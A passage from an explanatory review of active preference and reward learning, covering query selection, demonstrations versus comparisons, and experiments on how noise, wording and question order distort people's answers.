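The number of questions active selection saves also depends on how well the learner uses the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) shows this for reward functions built on neural networks. Calculating information gain requires a posterior, and an exact posterior over all the weights in a neural network takes too much computation. Zhou and Biyik compared five approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and finding a way through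 a maze. Each learner started with eight answers and received 60 more, to questions chosen either at random or by information gain. The simulated people gave the wrong answer to roughly 5 to 15 percent of questions.

Their own approximation, PreferenceEKF, describes the network with 200 numbers and adjusts them after each answer with a Kalman filter, a tool engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy readings. The table shows how much each learner gained from active selection, scored by how quickly its predictions of new answers improved. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least that large if active selection made no difference.

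| Approximation | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from active selection but still scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF when both used it. PreferenceEKF lost only about 0.01 when it switched to random questions, so it did better with random questions than the ensemble did with actively selected ones. If a learner makes poor use of answers, improving the learner may save more questions than choosing better questions would.

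The two strongest learners in this comparison, PreferenceEKF and the one that samples the last layer, also stopped benefiting from active selection when Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with two simpler scores. One score favored questions on which sampled networks disagreed, and the other favored questions whose answers were hardest to predict. The simulated robots they trained on the learned reward functions all performed about equally well, even though some of those functions predicted people's answers better than others.

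### Answers from real people

Zhou and Biyik also repeated their comparison with answers from real people, which crowd workers had given for an earlier dataset. Active selection didn't beat random selection for any of the five learners, and none of the learners predicted the answers well. The researchers suspect that the dataset mixes the preferences of people who disagree, which a learner designed for one person can't represent.

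Language models provide a more encouraging result. Companies that train them often use a reward model, which scores replies and is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, from February 2026, tests a simple rule for deciding which pairs need a human label. The learner estimates the reward gap for every pair, with a margin of error, and gives the pair a score:

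score = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 and a margin of 1.5. The true gap is probably between 0.5 and 3.5, and the first reply is better anywhere in that range. The score is −0.5, so the learner doesn't ask about the pair. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.6, so either reply could be better. Its score is 0.4, and the learner asks about it. A method that looked only at the margin would have asked about the first pair instead.

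In theory, the saving can be very large. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, 19 with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that spreads its questions evenly, as random selection does, needs about 20/0.1², or 2,000, answers to get every pair right, because it asks about the easy pairs as often as the hard one. The new rule needs about 20 + 1/0.1², or 120. Around 100 of those answers concern the hard pair, where the person would choose the better reply only 52 or 53 percent of the time. Someone who doesn't need to know the winner of a near-tie could stop much earlier.

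The paper also gives a more elaborate method and proves that the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. That factor is about 3 if people would decide the clearest pair in the pool the same way 95 percent of the time, and about 19 if they would decide it the same way 99.3 percent of the time.

The researchers tested the simple rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. A small language model, Gemma 2, turned the replies into lists of numbers, and the learner fitted a weighted sum to them. It requested labels in batches of 50, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. The learner predicted people's choices on new pairs more accurately with this rule than with random selection or any of four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early on and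 then stalled. A method that always selected the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later.

They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, rated the picks of the model trained with the new rule higher at all three labeling budgets, although some differences were within the margin of error. No people judged the replies, so this result depends on how well the judges match human preferences.

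Anthropic's labels also come from many people, so disagreement among labelers probably doesn't fully explain why active selection failed with the robotics labels. The robotics learners also had to fit a whole neural network to fewer than 70 answers, while the language-model learner fitted only a weighted sum and received 50 labels at a time.

In both experiments, people had given their answers long before the learner chose which ones to reveal. This is a fair test of how much information the answers contain, but people may answer differently when they face a long run of selected questions.

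Feng and colleagues did ask a live person, but only one, who already knew the task. This person answered 150 questions from their method and 150 from an older one, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials with the new method and hardly stood up with the old one. The difference is large, but one informed user's results are weak evidence of how other people would fare, and the study again didn't compare the method with choosing questions at random.

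### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the learner can choose the person as well as the question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, study a case in which all the people, whom they call teachers, share one reward function but differ in how consistently they act on it. They add a number β for consistency to the Bradley-Terry model:

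P(teacher picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

A teacher with β = 0 picks at random. The higher β is, the more reliably the teacher picks the better option.

Asking a less consistent teacher can reveal more about the size of a preference than asking the most consistent one. A teacher who never makes mistakes picks A over B whether A is slightly better or far better, so the answer doesn't show how much better A is. A less consistent teacher picks B fairly often when the two are close and rarely when A is far better, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the preference is.

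The table compares two hypothetical members of the kidney committee who have the same values, one with β = 10 and the other with β = 2. It shows how each would answer and how much the learner would gain from one answer if it started each time with two equally likely hypotheses.

| | β = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better patient when the reward gap is 0.5 | 99% | 73% |
| Picks the better patient when the reward gap is 2 | almost 100% | 98% |
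| Bits about which patient is better (by 0.5 either way) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Bits about how much better (0.5 or 2) | 0.003 | 0.11 |

One answer from the consistent member gives about six times as much information as one from the other member about which patient is better, but about a thirtieth as much about how much better.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, and pairs of restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. The pairs were random, so the methods differed only in which teacher they selected. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, selecting the teacher whose answer was expected to reduce the learner's error the most worked best, ahead of both always selecting the most consistent teacher and selecting one at random. This method typically began with consistent teachers and moved to less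 consistent ones as the learner grew more certain. Volume removal wouldn't have produced this strategy, because a more consistent teacher's answer removes more volume even when it teaches the learner less.

The learner in this simulation knows every teacher's β, which is a strong assumption. Answers alone reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, so a teacher with β = 2 and a gap of 1 answers exactly like one with β = 1 and a gap of 2. Teachers' mistakes also have to be random. If a committee member wavers because she is tired or the wording nudges her toward patient B, the learner will conclude that she sees little difference between the patients.

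Part of the measured advantage may not matter in practice either. The simulation scored the learner on how close it got to the true weights, including their overall scale, which only mistakes can reveal. A hospital that just wants to rank patients doesn't need to know the scale. The size of a preference matters more when a decision involves risk, such as a choice between a certain modest benefit and a small chance of a large one.

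### Did the questions change the people who answered?

None of these experiments can show whether queries change what people value, because the simulated people had fixed reward functions. The exoskeleton simulation came closest to modeling such a change. In some runs, the wearer's body adapted to the device over about 200 queries, so the same setting gradually came to have different effects. The learner adjusted for this by giving recent measurements more weight. But the value the wearer placed on each effect stayed the same.

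The two user studies with live participants could have tested for a value shift, but their published procedures include no step for doing so. Bıyık and colleagues may have made a shift harder to detect by asking participants, before the first question, to rank the features of the robot's behavior. The ranking was meant to encourage participants to be consistent, which is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but it is itself a query and could have led them to form preferences they did not yet have.

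The final test can't show whether the questions changed what participants wanted from the robot, because participants judged the two learned behaviors only after answering all 30 questions. Anyone whose preferences had changed would have judged both behaviors by the new preferences. And because the two methods' questions were mixed together, nobody could have traced a change to one method. A direct check would give each participant the same few comparisons before the session and again some days later, with one group answering active queries in between and another answering random ones.

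## When should the machine ask for a demonstration instead of a comparison?

A learner should usually ask for a demonstration early, when it knows little about what the person wants and the person can do the task well. Comparisons are better for settling details afterwards and for judging behavior that the person can't or shouldn't carry out. A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, such as steering a robot arm to a cup or driving a stretch of road in a simulator.

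### What a demonstration adds

In a comparison, the person chooses between two options that the learner picked. In a demonstration, she chooses from everything she could have done, including things the learner would never have thought to offer. The usual model treats a demonstration as a noisy choice from that much longer menu:

P(she takes route r) = e^(β × reward of r) / (the sum of e^(β × reward) over all possible routes)

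β measures how consistently she acts on her values, as it does for the teachers in Barnett and colleagues' simulation. With two routes and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

One answer can provide more than one bit when there are more than two options. Suppose a customer could steer a delivery robot home by any of four routes. The learner has four equally likely hypotheses, and under each one, a different route scores 3 points higher than the others.

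| Query | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Demonstration, good controls (β = 1) | 1.24 bits |
| Comparison of two routes (β = 1) | 0.36 bits |
| Demonstration, awkward controls (β = 0.2) | 0.06 bits |

If a person steers well, her demonstration teaches the learner more than three comparisons do. But if awkward controls mean she takes her favorite route only 38 percent of the time, a single comparison teaches the learner about six times as much as watching her.

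Awkward controls are common. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. For most of their experiments, the researchers set β for demonstrations at 0.02, a tenth of the value they used for a flawless simulated demonstration. Skilled demonstrations can mislead too. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so an owner would find a car that copied her driving too bold. Comparing two recorded drives only requires her to judge them.

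### Choosing where the demonstration starts

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. In the active version, the learner chooses the situation in which the person demonstrates. Most experiments use gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. The learner knows the map and how moves work, but not how much the person values each square. It scores every possible starting square, requests a demonstration from the highest-scoring one, updates its posterior and repeats. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares the main scoring methods and shows how the older ones go wrong.

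Manuel Lopes and two colleagues introduced the active version in 2009. Their learner asks about the square where it is most uncertain how likely the person is to take each action. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two squares and β = 2. On the first square, the better action is worth either 5 or 7 points and the other is worth 1. On the second, each of two actions is probably worth 3 points but might be worth 2, so either could be better. The learner's uncertainty score is 1 bit for the first square and 0.86 for the second, so it asks about the first. But it could only learn there whether the person takes the better action 99.97 percent or 99.9994 percent of the time. Watching the person choose once would provide about 0.0001 bits on the first square and 0.085 on the second.

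Daniel Brown and two colleagues proposed a score based on risk in 2018. For each starting square, the learner works out how much worse its current plan would be than the best plan under each plausible reward function. It asks about the square with the largest loss in a bad case, such as the 95th percentile. Suppose its plan has a 10 percent chance of losing 50 points from one square and is certain to lose 8 from another. The average loss is higher on the second square (8 against 5), but the 95th-percentile loss is higher on the first (50 against 8), so the learner asks about the first. This score suits tasks where avoiding a rare disaster matters more than average performance. But the loss may come from a decision several steps later, and the learner would learn more from a demonstration starting there.

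Measuring risk also helps determine when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) reports that a system can determine with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs for a task by combining risk-aware queries with bounds on its own performance.

With these two methods, the machine asks what the person would do on a single square. For driving, it is more natural to have the person drive for a while. In a method from 2023, the machine requests whole demonstrations and scores each starting square by how unpredictable the person's actions would be along the way. This has the same flaw as volume removal, which can favor a question whose answer is a coin flip. Bajgar and colleagues built a map with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every move there is equally pointless, so the person's moves are as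 unpredictable as possible, and the machine requests demonstrations from the jail forever.

Information gain avoids this. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it for whole demonstrations as follows:

1. Draw a set of plausible reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, simulate demonstrations from the candidate starting square.
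3. Divide the probability of each simulated demonstration under its own reward function by its average probability under all of them, and take the logarithm.
4. Average the results, and choose the square with the highest average.

In the jail, every reward function predicts the same aimless moves, so the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0. The learner therefore starts somewhere else. On that map, learners using information gain found the best plan within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

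The learner gained more from one whole demonstration than from one answer about a single square. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner gained more from answers about that many separate squares than from one demonstration. So the better choice depends on whether the person finds it easier to drive for a minute or to answer nine unrelated questions.

In their later paper, Bajgar and colleagues also tested a score that seeks information only about serious mistakes in the learner's current plan. One version gives more weight to the squares the plan visits most. On a 100-square map with two possible starting points, this version had eliminated those mistakes by the 50th query, ahead of the other methods. On a 64-square map where the agent could start anywhere, it did about as well as plain information gain and the risk score. The researchers prove a limit on how many queries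 a learner using this kind of score should need, but the limit is extremely loose. For 100 squares, five possible moves and a discount rate of 0.9 (a reward one step later counts 90 percent as much), it is trillions of queries.

A learner can choose the environment as well as the starting point. This helps because some reward functions lead to the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another, so no number of demonstrations in the first can distinguish them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner try the available environments in turn and then request demonstrations where it has the most left to learn. With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. Choosing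 among environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

The experts in these experiments were all simulated, which affects which requests look useful. Villin and colleagues' learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A simulated expert wanders at random in such a maze, so the learner infers that no square within reach is better than the others. A real person would be more likely to stop and complain. Since waiting is one of the moves, the learner might conclude that she likes the square where she stopped.

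### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues combine the two kinds of query in a method called DemPref. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, which the learner uses to form a rough posterior. The learner then asks comparison questions to refine it.

The researchers argue that the demonstration should come first because it provides the same information whenever it arrives, while the learner can choose better comparisons after seeing it. If the customer has already steered the robot around every lawn, the learner needn't ask whether she minds grass and can ask about something else. The researchers prove that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. The argument holds for a single comparison, but for several, the proof assumes that picking the best comparison at each step gives the best sequence, which isn't always true. It also assumes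 that the person would give the same demonstration before and after answering the questions.

In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the learner as much as 20 comparisons alone on a reaching task, 30 on a driving task and 35 on a spacecraft landing task. Three demonstrations helped more than one on the landing task and early in the driving task, but were worse than one on the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to give. Across 100 simulated people in each of four tasks, learners that saw the demonstration first had a consistent but slight advantage.

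The 15 people who steered the robot arm trained it in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot trained with both did the task better, and they would rather use that system again. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for its target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, which was closer in the test than in training. But participants didn't find the combined system easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each comparison. Nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but can't show that real people need to demonstrate at all.

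DemPref's rule about order applies when the learner doesn't control the demonstrations. If the learner can choose where demonstrations start, Bıyık and colleagues expect the best order to depend on how much effort each query takes and how much it reveals. Brown describes recent work in which a system chooses among several kinds of feedback, using models of the mistakes people make with each.

### Choosing between reward functions

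A good demonstration shows what the person thinks is best, but not how she would rank the alternatives. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) get this missing information by asking people to choose between candidate reward functions based on the behavior each would produce.

In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The flights she tests it on work out as follows.

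| Fare | Stops | Overnight | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 |

A traveler tells her AI assistant to minimize the fare, and it picks the $6 flight. She adds a $5 penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 flight, which is the right one. She thinks she is done, but she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights. On her next trip, the assistant books a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

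An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's instructions only as evidence of what works on the flights she tested. This makes the assistant properly unsure about overnight flights but gives it no way to resolve the doubt. In the active version, the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the fare, which leads to the $6 flight. The other also penalizes overnight flights, which leads to the $8 one. The question works because both flights are worse than the one she wants. She chooses the second reward function, so the assistant can infer that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

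Asking about inferior options can reveal much more than asking for the best one. With five candidates, a request for the best has five possible answers, but a series of pairwise choices can distinguish all 120 ways of ranking them. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated designers, using flights with 20 features and a navigation task. After as few as five queries, small sets of candidates, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behavior in new situations than the earlier method. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results substantially. However, the simulated designers made exactly the kind of errors built into the learner's model. A real person may also find it hard to choose between two reward functions that lead to very different behavior, so the researchers designed another query in which the person adjusts the weights of a few features while the learner fixes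 the rest.

Alice can say she would hate the $6 flight without taking it. A learner can likewise ask about dangerous behavior that nobody should carry out. A careful driver doesn't demonstrate crashes, so her driving can't show whether she would rather have the car hit a fence or a parked van. The learner could show her both crashes in a simulation and ask. Her answer would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and she might judge a simulated crash differently from a real one. Simulators also help with demonstrations, because the learner can ask her to drive through risky situations, which Bajgar and colleagues say may be rare in ordinary driving data.

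### How a request changes what people show

People behave differently when they are asked to demonstrate a task than when they are just doing it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments first presented in 2016. In one, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some just had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, the researchers expected people who were showing to prefer a route that couldn't be mistaken for a route to somewhere else. Those people took it 1.8 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. In a second experiment, with 58 people, some colors of tile were safe and others took away points. People who were showing walked across several safe colors and looped between them, which earned them nothing but made it clear which tiles were safe.

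Researchers have measured a difference between how people act when they are just doing a task and when they are showing someone how to do it, and this difference can help a learner. A standard algorithm that assumed people were just doing the task learned the rewards better from those who were showing it. Building a learner that expects to be taught is riskier. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a learner does worse when it mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching than when it mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior. For example, if someone takes a detour to avoid a puddle, a learner that expects a lesson may treat the detour as one.

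The situations a learner picks also seem to affect how people teach afterwards. Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Participants chose the starting positions for 10 demonstrations, let the robot choose them for the next 10, and then chose again. For half of the participants, the robot chose positions that went from easy to hard. For the rest, it chose the positions it was most uncertain about. Afterwards, seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group said they had changed how they taught, mostly by choosing harder positions over time. Five of the 13 in the other group also reported a change, often without understanding why the robot had chosen those positions.

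The robot's success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points between the first and last sets of demonstrations in the easy-to-hard group, but didn't rise in the other. However, each group's robot learned with a different algorithm, which may explain some of the difference. No group taught without guidance throughout, so the study can't separate the effect of the requests from the effect of practice. People in the easy-to-hard group failed a median of five times while producing 10 successful demonstrations, compared with 11 times in the other group, although both groups rated the workload about the same. An earlier experiment, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), did include a control group. Novices who received a score for their choice of demonstrations produced good ones, and the robot learned well from them.

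People also adapt their teaching to what they think the machine has learned, whether or not they are right. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a robot look toward its best guess at the correct next action, and found that this could improve people's teaching. But Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, a review of 20 studies, describe experiments in which robots that weren't learning anything also influenced how people taught. Their scripted movements and glances led people to exaggerate their actions and change their timing. Comparisons can create false impressions too. Bıyık and colleagues mention research suggesting that questions chosen by information gain, which concentrate on what the robot doesn't know, may lead people to underestimate what it has already learned.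 Someone with that impression might use her next demonstration to teach the robot something it already knows.

None of these studies tested whether the first example anchors people, so that they keep demonstrating something close to it. Hou and colleagues came closest, but their two groups saw different sequences from start to finish, so nobody could isolate the effect of the first request.

Value shifts are also unmeasured. Ho and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both told participants what to achieve, so they could detect changes in how people taught a goal but not in which goal they wanted. For example, a customer whose delivery robot keeps asking her to steer it past lawns might start to care about the grass.

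## How much do people's answers depend on how they are asked?

People answer easy questions the same way almost every time. When the options are close or the question is new to them, their answers vary from day to day, even if nothing else changes. Changing the wording can move nearly half of a group from one option to the other.

Researchers need a different experiment to detect each thing that can change an answer. They can measure noise, or random variation, by asking one person the same question several times. They can detect an answer shift by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and comparing their average answers. Researchers seldom test for a value shift, which also requires asking both groups the same neutral question later to see whether the difference remains.

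### Ten sessions of the same choices

Repeating a question is the mildest change a researcher can make to how it is asked. The committee member's pair of patients came from a kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, who had people judge 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. They ran the study twice. The second version had harder pairs and showed each of the six twice per session, and 52 people gave enough answers to analyze.

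A person's stability on a pair of patients is the percentage of times she picked her more frequent choice. It can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would average about 59 percent. The table gives the results from the second version.

| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
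| Contested pair 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 (the committee member's) | 53% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

Across both versions of the study, people departed from their usual choice on contested pairs 10 to 14 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent). These rates understate the problem for a learner that asks only once. Given how widely the scores varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same contested pair would disagree about one time in five. Some people never wavered on a contested pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six contested pairs.

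Haste doesn't explain the changes. On the committee member's pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they made it. The number of features people had to compare doesn't seem to explain them either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as did all three contested pairs, yet its stability was 99 percent. People probably rarely chose the wrong option by accident, since a pop-up asked them to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

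The best predictor of whether a person's answers stayed the same was how close she considered the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and used the weights to score both patients. On contested pairs, people with a larger gap between the scores gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs themselves. Still, the Bradley-Terry model predicts unstable answers for near-ties, and the simplest explanation is random variation. As the researchers point out, someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without changing her mind.

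They also tested whether people's way of deciding shifts between sessions, beyond random error. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs. For an artificial participant that applied a fixed list of rules, agreement was 89 percent, and the researchers conclude that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the artificial participant made no random errors, and such errors alone would have lowered its agreement.

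Models of two different people agreed on 73 percent of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person learned from only about 60 answers each.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Boerstler and colleagues always asked the same kind of question, but changing the kind of question can reverse the answer. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates were shown pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. The students first chose the bet they preferred, and later put a price on each bet separately.

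In an invented example, a student chooses a 90 percent chance of $10 over a 20 percent chance of $50. When asked later, she says she would sell the first bet for $8 and the second for $12, so her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic often found this pattern among people who had chosen the likelier win. They suggest that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward. Eye-tracking has since shown that people look more at the probabilities when they choose and more at the amounts when they bid.

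Students playing with a researcher's money might not try very hard, so the pair repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals there, whether the bets favored the player or the house.

A reversal is an answer shift and not just noise, because people err in a predictable direction, and we don't need to suppose that their values changed between the two tasks. It is unclear which answer has shifted, since choosing draws attention to the odds, pricing draws attention to the prize, and no third kind of question is obviously neutral. A learner that asks people to rate some outcomes and compare others may therefore end up with weights that partly reflect its mix of questions.

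### Lives saved and lives lost

People's answers can change with the wording of a question, even when the task stays the same. The classic demonstration is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Without action, 600 people will die. One program saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people in the first group chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, where either 400 people die or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. With this wording, most people tend to choose the gamble.

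Wording also affects the answers of people who think about such problems for a living. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman put similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, and 79 percent when they described deaths. The figures for the other group were 43 and 83 percent.

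If the philosophers were a single person who followed the Bradley-Terry model, the change of wording would have moved the reward gap by about 2.1 points, enough to raise someone's chance of choosing the gamble from 26 percent to 74 percent. A learner that always used one wording would get consistent answers and never detect the effect of the wording.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against the explanation that people take the two wordings to mean different things. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 will die" as "at least 400", they have good reason to prefer the sure thing in the first case and the gamble in the second. But these readings should produce the same pattern regardless of the order in which people see the wordings. When participants had just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording, their answers to the next one moved closer to an even split.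 Experts should also have known which reading the problem intends, and the effect was no smaller among them.

### What the person has just answered

That movement toward an even split is an order effect, in which one question influences the answer to the next. The same participants also judged runaway-train dilemmas. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody has to touch him. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

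Switch's average rating was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Push hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned pushing a man to his death seem to feel some pressure to condemn pulling the switch as well, while those who have accepted the switch seem to feel free to object to the push. The share of people who rated Switch and Push the same was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first.

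To try to reduce these effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the wording and order influenced them just as much. People who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem were also no less affected, so asking people whether they are sure of their views is a poor way to find out whether a question's wording or order will change their answers. Even among professors who specialize in ethics, the share who gave both dilemmas the same rating was 26 percent when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second.

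An order effect that changed someone's principles would come much closer to a value shift. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reported such an effect on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. They seemed to choose a principle that fit the judgments the order had led them to make.

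But in the later and larger study the figures were 59 and 62 percent, so the effect had vanished. A related effect did appear among the other academics. Of those who had judged Push, 60 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 percent of those who had judged Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. Everyone answered within a few minutes of reading the dilemmas, so even this shows only an answer shift. It is more worrying than a changed rating, though, because someone designing a learner might assume that asking about general principles avoids the trouble with particular cases.

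### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Most people who label data for AI training answer each question once, so nobody knows how consistent their answers would be if they were asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where people had answered the same question more than once. Their guiding idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described a milder case, constructed preferences, which depend on what the question brings to mind.

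Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating each of their four kinds of response differently. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In every example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
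| Constructed preference | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask better questions, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

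To sort responses into these kinds, they propose four diagnostics, which all compare answers that ought to match:

- Temporal consistency means giving the same answer when the item comes up again later. Failing this test suggests a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency means giving the same answer when only the wording changes. Failing it suggests a constructed preference.
- Order consistency means preferring the same reply when the two replies trade places. People who fail may be taking shortcuts, such as always picking the one on the left.
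- Cross-item consistency means taking similar positions on different items that involve the same value. Failing it can mean that the person has no position or hasn't settled on one.

A person can pass all four and still mislead the learner. If she takes "helpful" to mean informative but the designer meant supportive, she will answer consistently about the wrong thing. To detect this, designers have to compare how different groups respond to the same items or ask people what they thought the question meant.

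In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical reply twice with a difference of at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the sample contains only inconsistent scores. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so a greeting with a changed score counted as a non-attitude more or less by definition. The 44 cases do show noise in people's scores, some of it very large, because the wording was identical each time.

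To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows nothing about reactors could easily read the second request as a question about efficiency. Some of these differences would have appeared even with identical wording, and because people rated each wording only once, it is unknown how much of the variation is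 noise and how much is due to wording.

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms requests. The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent if the variation in her ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, was high relative to the variation across random sets of her ratings. They then simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether each request was harmful.

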